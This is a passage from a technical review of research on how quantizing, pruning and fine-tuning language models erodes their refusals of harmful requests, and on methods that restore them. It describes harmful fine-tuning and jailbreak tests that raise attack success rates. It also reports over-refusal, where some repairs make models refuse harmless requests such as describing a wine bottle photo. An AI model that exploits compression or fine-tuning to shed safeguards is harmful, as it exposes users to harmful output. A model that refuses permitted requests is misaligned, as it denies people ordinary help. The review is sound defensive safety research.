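| 20% | 13.9% | 68% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| None | 42.2% | 0% | – | 6.4 |

They cite the jump from 1.6% to 42.2% as proof that identifying safety-critical weights is crucial, but the 42.2% in the bottom row is for the model without any repair. Training all the weights, as in the top row, gives the lowest attack success rate and the highest utility. The table shows that training works and that selecting 60% of the weights saves 43% of the time with almost no loss of safety.

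It is less clear whether the score picks the right weights. Training the top 20% of weights by score recovered two thirds of the lost safety, which fits the idea that safety is concentrated in part of the model. But training a random 20% might have worked as well, and Chen and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The repair is also much larger than "patch" suggests. By default it selects most of the weights and uses an adapter of rank 2,048. For one of Llama-2-7B's 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrices, such an adapter contains 2 × 4,096 × 2,048 = 16.8 million numbers, exactly as many as the matrix. The appendix instead gives a rank of 128, which would reduce this to about 1 million. Anyone reproducing the result would have to try both ranks.

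The appendix also gives a β of 0.01, which sets only a weak penalty for drifting from the quantized model. In the earlier DPO example, with β = 0.1, a gap of 5 between the two log-ratios reduced the loss from 0.693 to 0.474. With β = 0.01, the same gap reduces it only to 0.668, and reaching 0.474 takes a gap of 50. Training therefore keeps widening the gap long after the model has begun to prefer the right answer.

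### Comparison with ordinary training

If selection matters little, plain DPO should repair a quantized model about as well as DPO with selection. Chen and colleagues tested this by training two 4-bit versions of Llama-2 on Alpaca for two epochs (passes through the data). They also tried supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | LLM-QAT version, attack success | LLM-QAT version, GPU hours | QLoRA version, attack success | QLoRA version, GPU hours |
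|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 12.4% | 8.4 | 26.9% | 3.4 |
| Plain DPO | 1.5% | 9.6 | 2.4% | 3.8 |
| Q-resafe | 1.6% | 1.2 | 2.4% | 1.2 |

Plain DPO made both models as safe as Q-resafe did. Supervised fine-tuning left far more of the damage, so most of the repair seems to come from DPO's comparison of good and bad answers.

Q-resafe's clear advantage is speed, since plain DPO took three times as long on the QLoRA version and eight times as long on the LLM-QAT version. Selecting which weights to train probably accounts for only part of this, because in the previous experiment training all the weights took only 1.75 times as long as training 60% of them (2.1 hours against 1.2). Plain DPO may have trained the full weight matrices of the LLM-QAT version instead of an adapter, which would help explain why it took 9.6 hours, but the paper doesn't describe this set-up.

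The 1.2 hours is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues report it both for two epochs of Alpaca and for one epoch of UltraChat_200k, which has about 200,000 conversations. Two 200-token answers per conversation would total 80 million tokens. Processing them with a 7-billion-parameter model, including the reference model's share, takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or about three hours on an A100 processor at its theoretical peak speed. The training run therefore probably used only part of the dataset. Chen and colleagues also don't state whether the time includes generating the answers, which requires running both models on every prompt.

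### Lower precision and other formats

Q-resafe repaired less of the damage at very low precision. With UltraChat as training data, the repaired Llama-2 had an attack success rate of 1.6% at 8 bits, 1.8% at 4, 5.9% at 3 and 12.4% at 2.

The recovery ratio at 2 bits depends on which quantized model Chen and colleagues started from, which they don't specify for this experiment. Unrepaired 2-bit versions complied with between 36.9% (LLM-QAT) and 82.0% (QLoRA) of requests. The repair recovered 67% of the loss if they started from the LLM-QAT version and 85% if they started from the QLoRA version. In either case, the repaired model complies about 40 times as often as the original.

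The comparison across bit-widths doesn't include utility. This matters most at 2 bits, where Kharinaev and colleagues found more gibberish, because such a model may comply less often without having learned to refuse.

Chen and colleagues also repaired three versions in formats from the bitsandbytes library. The attack success rate fell from 19.2% to 5.2% for LLM.int8(), from 23.9% to 5.5% for NF4 and from 35.2% to 6.0% for FP4. All three started out safer than the model whose rate fell from 42.2% to 1.8%, but ended up less safe. The paper does not explain why. Either the repair works less well on these formats or the test conditions differed.

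### What else the training changes

Training on UltraChat can restore refusals even though most of its prompts give neither the quantized model nor the original any reason to refuse. This is most likely because the training makes the quantized model behave more like the original in general, which includes refusing harmful requests.

Earlier work supports this reading. In *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) used the same pairing of answers to make quantized chatbots converse better. They traced much of the damage from quantization to small differences in probability between the top two candidate tokens.

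In one example, the 7-billion-parameter model Mi:dm was asked to explain the circle of fifths, a diagram used in music theory. At the seventh token, the original model gave "musical" a probability of 46.1% and "visual" 14.9%. The 4-bit AWQ version gave them 17.4% and 32.4%, and went on to describe a circle divided into 360 degrees. After training on the paired answers, "musical" was again more likely than "visual", at 29.5% to 23.0%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not recover. It was 46.6% at full precision, 45.1% with AWQ and 45.0% after training.

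Lee and colleagues' result matches what the thin-margin explanation of lost refusals predicts, because the training corrected a close decision without restoring general knowledge, though they did not study harmful requests. If a refusal depends on an equally close decision, the same training could restore it even though none of the training prompts were harmful.

However, imitating the original doesn't explain all of Q-resafe's results, because a repair that only restored the original's behaviour should score about the same as the original. In the main UltraChat test, the repaired 4-bit Llama-2 scored 7.14 on MT-Bench and the 8-bit version scored 7.29, compared with 6.65 for the original. Gemma scored 6.25 at full precision and 6.75 at 4 bits.

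One possible reason is that DPO can overshoot, since it keeps rewarding the model for moving away from the quantized answers even after it matches the original, particularly with such a low β. The training data may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues write that two GPT-based systems played the user and the assistant to generate training pairs. If some of the preferred answers came from a GPT model, the repaired model may have learned a style that GPT-4, the grader in MT-Bench, scores more highly.

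The gain did not extend to AlpacaEval, another benchmark graded by GPT-4, where the repaired 4-bit Llama-2 scored 69.7%, slightly below the original's 71.4%. Training on UltraChat's longer conversations may have helped only with MT-Bench's two-turn format. Without a control that trains the full-precision model on the same pairs, nobody can tell how much of the final safety comes from undoing quantization damage and how much from additional training that would have changed any model.

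These utility scores rule out a model that refuses nearly everything, but Chen and colleagues did not test for over-refusal.

When Chen and colleagues used riskier data, with ten harmful examples, the repaired Llama-2 complied with 13.5% of requests, compared with 71% to 85% for the ordinary quantization methods. This gap is less impressive than it looks, because those methods train on the harmful answers in the dataset, whereas Q-resafe, according to its algorithm, takes only the prompts and gets its preferred answers from the original model. Harmful prompts also left the repaired model less safe than harmless ones did (13.5% against 1.8%), which is odd because they give it direct practice in refusing, though ten examples may be too few for that practice to help.

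### Repair without training

Chen and colleagues also tested a version without training. They scored the weights of the full-precision model, kept the selected ones at 16 bits and rounded the rest. They compared this version with AWQ under the six sampling settings described earlier. The table shows attack success rates averaged over those settings.

| Model | Full precision | AWQ, 4-bit | Selected weights at 16 bits, rest at 4 | Recovery ratio |
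|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.6% | 36.4% | 25.0% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 9.7% | 15.9% | 10.3% | 90% |

This variant's safety results are about as good as the trained version's, but the paper's "4-bit" label for it is misleading. By default, the method leaves 60% of the weights unchanged, so the average is 11.2 bits per weight, the same as in the main experiments by Al Hakim and colleagues. Llama-2 would shrink from 12.6 gigabytes to about 8.8, whereas the paper lists 3.5 gigabytes for the trained 4-bit version. With most of its weights unchanged, it is unsurprising that the model behaves much like the original.

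Llama-2 scored 6.51 on MT-Bench with AWQ and 6.52 with the selected weights protected. Restoring those weights hardly affected the score, so the rise to 7.14 must come from the training.

*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025), which proposes a competing method, objects that Q-resafe needs additional curated data and works only for weight-only, mixed-precision quantization. The mixed-precision objection applies to Q-resafe's training-free variant but not to its main method, which rounds its correction to the same format as the other weights. "Curated" is also a little strong, because the prompts need no labels or reference answers. Q-resafe's need for the original model or a good substitute is a more serious practical constraint.

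### Repairing a model during fine-tuning

Many people train a quantized model further for their own task, usually by adding an adapter as QLoRA does. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes a method meant to limit damage to the model's safety from the start, rather than treat it afterwards as Q-resafe does.

According to this paper, quantized models lose more safety during fine-tuning than full-precision models do, and rounding error causes the difference in two stages. In the first, the *initial safety shift*, fine-tuning starts from the rounded weights, so the model has already moved away from its safety training. In the second, the *distorted optimization path*, training computes gradients at the rounded weights, so each update can point in a slightly different direction than it would at full precision.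 These differences can add up over many steps.

The paper's method, Explicit-Safety Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning (ExSQF), has one remedy for each stage. Before fine-tuning, it calculates the LoRA adapter's starting values from the rounding error and a projection that uses a *safety matrix*. Related methods build such a matrix by comparing a safety-trained model with its base model. An ordinary LoRA adapter has no effect at the start, so it leaves the whole rounding error in place. After fine-tuning, ExSQF makes a second round of adjustments to correct the deviations that built up during training.

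According to its abstract, ExSQF recovers more safety than any earlier method and beats an existing safety-aware method for full-precision models, while preserving performance on the user's task. The abstract gives no figures, so its results can't be compared with Q-resafe's.

Other experiments give mixed support for the premise that quantized models are more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues found a gap for Llama-2 after ten harmful examples, but it nearly closed with 100 for some methods. *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) found a small difference in the other direction after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat and a GPTQ version of it on 1,000 ordinary examples mixed with 100 harmful ones. The attack success rate reached 89.4% for the full-precision model and 83.7% for the quantized one. Both rates are so high that this test could hardly have detected extra vulnerability.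 Rounding error may matter mainly when the fine-tuning is light.

Le also proposes repairing quantized models by projecting their adapters into a *safety-aligned subspace*, a set of directions in which changes to the weights should preserve safety. The evidence so far is one small table. Safe LoRA, an existing projection method for full-precision models, reduced the quantized model's attack success rate from 83.7% to 0.19%. The quality of its dialogue summaries barely changed, with the word-overlap score falling from 44.4 to 44.1. A variant called SPLoRA reduced the attack success rate to zero, with a word-overlap score of 42.9.

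These results show that projection can undo harmful fine-tuning in a quantized model, but not that it repairs the damage from quantization, because Le gives no safety score for the quantized model before fine-tuning. Both methods derive their subspace from full-precision models. Le's new idea is to rebuild the subspace from the quantized weights, in case the original directions no longer fit, but he has not yet reported results.

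## Can compression itself preserve or restore safety?

Compression involves choices such as how to scale and clip weights before rounding them, or which weights to delete. Ordinary methods make these choices to reproduce the model's outputs on general text, an objective that largely leaves out refusals. Some researchers have built safety into the objective, which avoids a separate repair afterwards. This has preserved slightly more safety in quantized models, and one method reversed most of the safety loss that fine-tuning had caused before compression. But researchers did not test the three main methods for over-refusal, and some of the largest gains appeared in models that had also become less capable.

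### Contrastive alignment loss

*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, by Wee and colleagues, starts from the idea that rounding can push a chat model back towards its *pre-trained* version, from before safety fine-tuning. Wee and colleagues cite some precedent for this, a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that quantized models can recover up to 83% of sensitive information they had been trained to forget.

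Their method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ), rounds both weights and activations to 4 bits, which does more damage than rounding the weights alone. Like several recent methods, it inserts an invertible matrix T into each layer:

$$WX = (WT)(T^{-1}X)$$

At full precision, T cancels out and the layer's output stays the same. After rounding it no longer cancels exactly, so different choices of T produce different rounding errors. CAQ leaves the original weights frozen and searches for a T whose errors do less damage to safety. It does this by minimizing

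$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, p_Q\big)_{S_{\text{top}}} - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, p_Q\big)_{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

where p_chat, p_pre and p_Q are the next-token probabilities of the chat model, the pre-trained model and the quantized model. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model on S_top, the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely. The second pushes it away from the pre-trained model on S_diff, the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two full-precision models. Within each set, the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The constant α, set to 0.75, controls the strength of the push.

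Suppose both sets contain only "I", which begins a refusal, and "Sure". The chat model gives "I" a probability of 90%, the pre-trained model 30% and the quantized model 60%. The loss is then 0.226 − 0.75 × 0.184 = 0.09. If the quantized model matched the chat model, the loss would be −0.77, but if it gave "I" a probability of 99%, the loss would be even lower, at −1.82. Minimizing the loss can therefore make the quantized model favour refusal more strongly than the chat model it is supposed to preserve.

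In an appendix, Wee and colleagues wrongly claim that a simpler version of their loss, with α = 1 and the whole vocabulary, reaches its minimum when the quantized model equals the chat model. This version has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the quantized model's probability approaches zero for any token to which the pre-trained model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. In their experiments, it raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B from about 8 to more than 69,000. Restricting the push to S_diff kept perplexity at about 8.4, so the restriction works in practice even though the loss still rewards overshooting.

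CAQ needs very little data. The researchers used 128 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with no harmful requests or safety labels. CAQ also needs the pre-trained model, which developers of open models often release. However, fine-tuning may change a chat model's predictions on Wikipedia text in many ways unrelated to safety, such as tone and formatting, and the loss preserves those changes too.

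The main test was SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about topics such as illegal activities, mental health and privacy. The table gives accuracy in per cent. All quantized versions use 4-bit weights and activations.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, full precision | 50.3 | 42.7 | 61.9 |
| Chat model, full precision | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
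| GPTQ | 36.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| OSTQuant | 57.5 | 48.9 | 66.5 |
| CAQ | 60.1 | 49.7 | 66.8 |

CAQ's lead over GPTQ is weak evidence about safety, because GPTQ broke these models when it also rounded the activations. Llama-2's perplexity rose from 7 to more than 3,000. OSTQuant is a better comparison, since CAQ uses the same transformations with a different loss. Compared with OSTQuant, CAQ recovered 51% of the lost accuracy for Llama-3.1, 73% for Llama-2 (which had lost only 1.1 points) and 10% for Qwen2.

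The Llama-3.1 result is probably slightly too favourable, because the researchers compared values of α on the same model and benchmark. The neighbouring values of 0.5 and 1 gave 58.1% and 59.0%. Changing the loss also made Llama-2 less accurate. Its average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks was 1.1 points lower with CAQ than with OSTQuant, and its accuracy on MNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, was 6.4 points lower.

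SafetyBench is also a weak test of refusal. Al Hakim and colleagues found that GPTQ reduced Llama-3.1's accuracy on it by 41.8 points, to 34.7%, while the model's attack success rate on Do-Not-Answer rose by only 0.6 points. A model can evidently lose much of its ability to answer questions about safety and still refuse harmful requests. The evidence about refusals under CAQ comes from one model, Qwen2-7B, which had a lower attack success rate on AdvBench with CAQ than with the other quantization methods.

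### Q-realign

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to repair a model whose refusals have been weakened by *fine-tuning*. This is meant to save a step, since developers who fine-tune a model for a particular task often quantize it afterwards anyway and can restore its safety at the same time.

The method relies on the original chat model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Tan and colleagues gave that model 500 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and 500 harmful ones from the BeaverTails dataset, and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens. For each layer, they then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes a score w·h + b from the activations h and labels the request harmful if the score is positive. In every layer, the probe classified over 90% of held-out examples correctly.

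Next, they quantized the fine-tuned model layer by layer with OmniQuant, a method that learns how to scale activations and where to clip extreme weights before rounding. For each calibration example, Q-realign minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-y)\,\lVert Wh - \hat{W}\hat{h} \rVert_2^2 \;+\; y\,\lambda \log\big(1 + e^{-(w \cdot \hat{h} + b)}\big)$$

The hats mark quantized values, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The label y is 0 for harmless examples and 1 for harmful ones, so the first term applies only to harmless examples and trains the quantized layer to reproduce the fine-tuned layer's output. The second term applies only to harmful examples. It falls from λ × 1.31 when the probe gives a harmful request's activations a score of −1 to λ × 0.13 when the score is 2. Training therefore moves these activations further onto the *harmful* side of the probe's boundary, where the original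 model recognized and refused harmful requests.

Tan and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on five versions of Alpaca with 0% to 20% harmful examples. The table shows attack success rates (%) on AdvBench requests. Q-realign used 8 bits for both weights and activations. PTST, the best of the other methods on average, leaves out the safety prompt during fine-tuning and adds it when the model is in use.

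| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.07 | 40.38 | 44.23 | 48.08 | 50.96 | 37.34 |
| PTST | 0.96 | 11.53 | 15.00 | 16.54 | 19.61 | 12.73 |
| Q-realign | 0.77 | 7.88 | 8.65 | 9.96 | 10.97 | 7.64 |

Average accuracy on MMLU was 47.2% with Q-realign and 47.9% without any defence. The method also reduced attack success on two other models fine-tuned with 10% harmful data, from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma-2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Repairing a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

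The projection method Safe LoRA almost eliminated harmful answers in Le's experiment, but here it lowered the average only to 30.5%. Its success depends on the set-up, and Q-realign's may too.

Measuring how much of the improvement comes from the safety term requires comparing Q-realign with ordinary quantization of the same fine-tuned model. The paper is inconsistent about whether it made this comparison. According to the main text, all the other methods stayed in floating point, but according to an appendix, the undefended baseline was quantized too. If the baseline was not quantized, ordinary 8-bit rounding could account for some of the difference, though probably not much, since the 8-bit models that Al Hakim and colleagues tested behaved almost like the originals.

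Varying the calibration data gives better evidence for the safety term. By default, Tan and colleagues calibrate on 150 harmful and 50 harmless examples. When they reduced the harmful share from 75% to 50%, the attack success rate rose from 8.65% to 15.77%, while accuracy hardly changed. Using only harmful examples removed the reconstruction term, and the model became incoherent.

At 4 bits, the results depend on whether only the weights are rounded or the activations too. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, attack success was 13.6% and MMLU accuracy was 45.4%, so the repair still removed most of the damage. With both weights and activations at 4 bits, attack success fell to 2.9%, but accuracy also fell to 28.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and Tan and colleagues call that safety score meaningless.

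These experiments don't show whether Q-realign can repair damage caused by quantization. Testing that would require a chat model that had not been fine-tuned again and that refused fewer harmful requests only because of rounding. In principle, the same loss function could help, because the probes come from the model before it was damaged.

The main risk is over-refusal. The probes were trained on harmless examples from one collection and harmful examples from another, so they may partly detect differences in style or topic. Attack success fell on AdvBench, a third collection, which suggests that the probes also capture something more general. But they could still classify a harmless question as harmful if it contains alarming words.

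### Pruning to strengthen a safety prompt

A *safety prompt* is an instruction, added to the user's request, that tells the model to refuse harmful content. Li, Wang and Duan (2026), in *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*, prune vision-language models so that they follow such a prompt more reliably. (These are different researchers from the Li and colleagues who devised Hierarchical Safety Realignment.)

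They run 128 harmful images through the model twice, once with the safety prompt and once without it. For each input j to a layer, they compare the size of the activations, A, and score every weight attached to that input:

$$S_j = \lVert A_j^{\text{prompt}} \rVert^2 - \lVert A_j^{\text{no prompt}} \rVert^2, \qquad \text{score}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \sqrt{\max(S_j, 0)}$$

The method then deletes the weights with the lowest scores, without retraining. It resembles Wanda, but its scores use only the increase in activation size caused by the prompt instead of the total size.

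The difference can reverse which weights are deleted. In the earlier Wanda example, the weights 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.04 had inputs with norms of 10, 1, 1 and 20, and Wanda deleted −0.70 and 0.33. Suppose a safety prompt changes the norms to 10, 5, 2 and 15. The new scores are 0, 3.43, 0.57 and 0, so safety-potential pruning keeps −0.70 and 0.33 and deletes the other two. A weakness of this method is that an input that is equally active with and without the prompt scores zero, however much the model depends on it.

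The researchers tested the method on three sets of jailbreaks. The table shows average attack success rates in per cent. The pruned models have 50% sparsity, and all versions except those in the first numeric column use the safety prompt.

| Model | Unpruned, no safety prompt | Unpruned | Wanda | SparseGPT | Safety-potential pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 35.6 | 22.0 | 29.6 | 28.9 | 16.5 |
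| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 27.3 | 13.4 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34.7 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 20.1 | 0.8 |

A control experiment makes these figures less impressive. Li, Wang and Duan repeated the selection with "You are a helpful assistant" in place of the safety prompt. At 50% sparsity, the resulting Qwen model was as safe on their two jailbreak sets as the one selected with the safety prompt, and the LLaVA model was safer, but both were much less capable. Qwen's accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about text in images, was 68.9% with the general prompt and 81.4% with the safety prompt. At this sparsity, choosing weights by their response to a safety prompt mainly preserved capability.

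The evidence of a safety benefit is clearer at 20% sparsity, though mostly for LLaVA. On FigStep, which hides harmful requests in images of text, LLaVA's attack success rate was 24.4% after pruning with the general prompt and 1.0% with the safety prompt. For Qwen, the rates were 9.4% and 7.6%.

The method was less consistent on text-only models. The next table gives attack success rates, as percentages, on the 2,250 jailbreak prompts that Hasan and colleagues used to show that mild pruning can increase refusal.

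| Version | Llama-2-7B, no safety prompt | Llama-2-7B, safety prompt | Vicuna-7B, no safety prompt | Vicuna-7B, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 30.4 | 9.8 | 94.6 | 87.0 |
| Wanda, 50% | 24.8 | 3.6 | 98.3 | 86.3 |
| Safety-potential pruning, 50% | 8.4 | 0.7 | 93.7 | 91.8 |

Llama-2 became much safer even without the safety prompt, but its accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 33.2% to 28.8%. Vicuna's safety hardly improved without the prompt and got worse with it.

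Li, Wang and Duan suggest that vision-language models contain denser safety-critical networks than text-only ones. A simpler explanation is that pruning can only strengthen an existing response to the safety prompt, which lowered the attack success rate by 20.6 points for the unpruned Llama-2 but by only 7.6 for Vicuna. InstructBLIP, which is built on the same Vicuna model, did well after pruning, but it faced different jailbreaks and improved with Wanda and SparseGPT too.

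All three jailbreak sets contain only harmful requests, so they can't detect over-refusal, which the design encourages. The calibration images show things such as alcohol, cigarettes and knives, and the request is only to describe the scene. The safety prompt tells the model to refuse if an image contains alcohol or weapons, so by that standard, refusing to describe a photograph of a wine bottle is a success.

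### Are safety examples in the calibration data enough?

The simplest way to build safety into compression is to leave the method alone and add refusals to its calibration data. Chhabra and Khalili tested this with Wanda pruning and, as described earlier, found that it prevented most of the loss of safety under a suffix attack. They also tried an attack that manipulates how the model samples its tokens. Its success rate against Llama-3 was 5.4% before pruning, 11.2% after pruning with ordinary calibration and 7.0% with refusal calibration. When the attacker also left out the markers that normally surround a user's instruction, the rates were 4.6%, 12.0% and 7.6%. Refusal calibration thus prevented 72% of the increase in the first case and 59% in the second.

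This is encouraging for such a simple change, but the test compared two extremes, a calibration set containing only refusals and one filtered to remove anything related to safety. A developer would more likely mix the two, which Chhabra and Khalili did not try. They also did not run the comparison for quantization, since they calibrated AWQ only on the Pile, a large collection of general text.

The choice of calibration examples can matter as much as their number. When Li, Wang and Duan varied the number of harmful images from 2 to 512, safety peaked at around 64 and then declined. They also repeated the pruning six times with different sets of 128 images. The results varied modestly at 20% sparsity but much more at 50%, so a single calibration run is weak evidence about a heavily pruned model.

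Even well-chosen examples can only preserve what the model already does. If fine-tuning has taught it to answer harmful requests, adding such requests to the calibration data would help preserve those answers. Q-realign therefore switches off the reconstruction term for harmful inputs and relies on probes from the earlier, safer model.

Safety examples can also preserve a model's excessive caution. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* reports this for models retrained after whole layers were removed. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on a mixture that included safety examples reproduced this pattern. Retraining on a different mixture without safety examples produced a model that refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. The gap between the two refusal rates was 46 points in the original model and 44 points in the model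 retrained without safety examples. By this rough measure, the safety examples made the model refuse more often but hardly improved its ability to tell unsafe prompts from harmless ones.

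## Do repairs for fine-tuned models also serve compressed ones?

Some repairs for fine-tuned models probably also work on compressed ones, but researchers have tested most of them only at full precision. The most direct evidence for quantized models is Le's small experiment, in which Safe LoRA repaired damage that came mainly from harmful training data rather than rounding. Whether the other methods work depends on what each one changes and whether a compressed model can hold that change.

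### Adding a safety vector

The simplest repair, RESTA, adds a fixed correction to the weights. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced it with the formula

$$\hat{\theta} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unaligned}}$$

Here θ_tuned is the fine-tuned model's weights, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The *safety vector* δ_safe is the difference between a chat model that refuses harmful requests and a version of it that doesn't. To make the second version, the researchers trained the chat model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. They didn't use the pre-trained model because it also differs from the chat model in helpfulness.

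The method assumes that fine-tuning adds a useful change to the weights but also moves them away from safety, by −λδ_safe. The repair reduces this movement to −(λ − γ)δ_safe. If λ is 0.6 and γ is 0.5, the repair cancels five sixths of the movement.

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets, covering programming, mathematics and instructions in three languages. On their own set of 550 harmful questions, the original model gave harmful answers to 2.2%. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised the average to 33.6%, and RESTA lowered it to 13.2%, removing 65% of the increase. After full fine-tuning, RESTA lowered the rate from 22.2% to 4.7%, removing 87% of the increase. Task scores fell by less than one point on average. The 100 questions used to build the safety vector came from the same set of 550, which inflates these results, but after LoRA fine-tuning RESTA also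 removed 74% of the increase in harmful answers on a separate set.

The formula assumes that the loss of safety comes from a movement along −δ_safe, which doesn't fit quantization well. Rounding pushes some weights up and others down, so there is little reason to expect the errors to add up to such a movement. Adding the vector might still make a quantized model refuse more often, but by strengthening refusal in general instead of cancelling the rounding error.

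### Filtering the safety vector

A safety vector also contains changes that have nothing to do with safety, and these can damage the model. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, try to filter them out. They build the vector from 500 harmful examples, then run 128 harmful requests with refusals through the safe model and record each layer's outputs. A standard matrix decomposition finds the directions in which these outputs vary most. LSSF keeps the part of the vector that lies along the leading r directions:

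$$\hat{\theta} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha\, U U^{\top} \delta_{\text{safe}}$$

The columns of U are the retained directions, and α sets the strength. The full method also gives extra weight to the first few directions. The value of r varies by layer. If direction i accounts for a share p_i of the squared variation, it contributes −p_i log p_i to the layer's *entropy*, and LSSF adds directions until their contributions exceed a chosen share of the total. Suppose four directions account for 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% of the variation. The first two contribute 66% of the entropy and the first three contribute 85%, so with a threshold of 80%, LSSF keeps three.

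The table shows results after LoRA fine-tuning on a task of sorting questions into topics. Accuracy is the percentage of questions sorted correctly, and refusals are the percentage of AdvBench requests refused.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, refusals | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 68 | 20 | 63 | 4 |
| RESTA | 63 | 94 | 25 | 33 |
| LSSF | 68 | 100 | 64 | 100 |

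RESTA did far worse on Llama-3.1 than it had on Llama-2 in the original paper. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and a weaker correction might have done less damage. Still, the result shows that an unfiltered safety vector can ruin a model.

LSSF may do more than restore the original model's safety. Its refusal scores are perfect, but in another experiment in the same paper, Llama-3.1 refused only 87% of AdvBench requests before any fine-tuning, so the repaired model seems more cautious than the original. The main experiments don't measure whether it also refuses harmless requests.

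Zhou, Qiu and colleagues conclude that safety occupies its own subspace, separate from general ability, but *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* found no such separation. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues' best evidence comes from training Llama-3.1 to resist jailbreaks. Ordinary training cut its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 68.3 to 20.0. When they filtered the change produced by that training and added only what remained to the original model, it resisted the attacks equally well and scored 68.5. The filter removed something that harmed ability, but this doesn't prove that what remained concerns only safety.

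### Projecting the fine-tuning update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, modify the change that fine-tuning made instead of adding a new one. For each layer, they subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of an aligned one to get a matrix V. They then replace the LoRA update ΔW with CΔW, where

$$C = \frac{V V^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert_F}$$

and ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. They do this only in layers where ΔW and CΔW point in sufficiently different directions. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) relies on the same comparison, treating a close match between the two as a sign that fine-tuning preserved safety.

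Most developers of open models publish both a pre-trained and a chat version, so V can be obtained without any training. The choice of unaligned model may not matter much. For Qwen-2, *SafeMERGE* (2025) compared the pre-trained model with an alternative that used a model trained on 500 safety examples, and found that most of the projections stayed the same.

In one test, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 3.0% to 45.5%, and Safe LoRA lowered it to 8.8% by changing seven layers. The word-overlap score of the summaries fell from 50.7% to 49.8%. For Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 6.4% to 20.6%, and Safe LoRA lowered it to 10.3%, but they had to change about 35% of the layers.

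Calling C a projection is somewhat misleading. If V is a 2 × 2 matrix with 0.3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, it covers both directions, so a true projection would leave any update unchanged. C multiplies the first component of the update by 0.28 and the second by 0.03. Safe LoRA may therefore work largely by shrinking the update in the layers it selects.

One result fits this explanation. Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2 only on harmful examples and then applied C in every layer. The attack success rate returned to 3.03%, the same as the original model's, and the MT-Bench score was 6.34, against 6.31 for the original. Deleting the adapter would have had almost the same effect. But they report that a true projection worked almost as well, so shrinkage may not be the whole explanation.

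Safe LoRA suits a quantized model with a separate adapter, because the adapter stays at higher precision and the 4-bit weights don't change. It is much less useful when the compression itself caused the damage. Hsu and colleagues give a version for full fine-tuning that applies the projection matrix C to the difference between the new and old weights. For a quantized model, that difference would be the rounding error. Shrinking the error would move the weights back towards their full-precision values, but rounding them again would recreate much the same quantized model.

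### Retraining on a few safety examples

Brief retraining may restore safety with far fewer examples than the thousands common in safety fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmless Alpaca examples. One version of Llama, which had received extra safety training, initially complied with none of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, but complied with 85.7% after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Retraining it on ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0%. Even after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough to restore safety in both model families.

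Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts the step that turns this recognition into a refusal. To test this, they copied the safe model's final-layer activations into the damaged model at the position where the reply begins, which restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance. Starting the damaged model's reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered its attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.8% without changing the weights.

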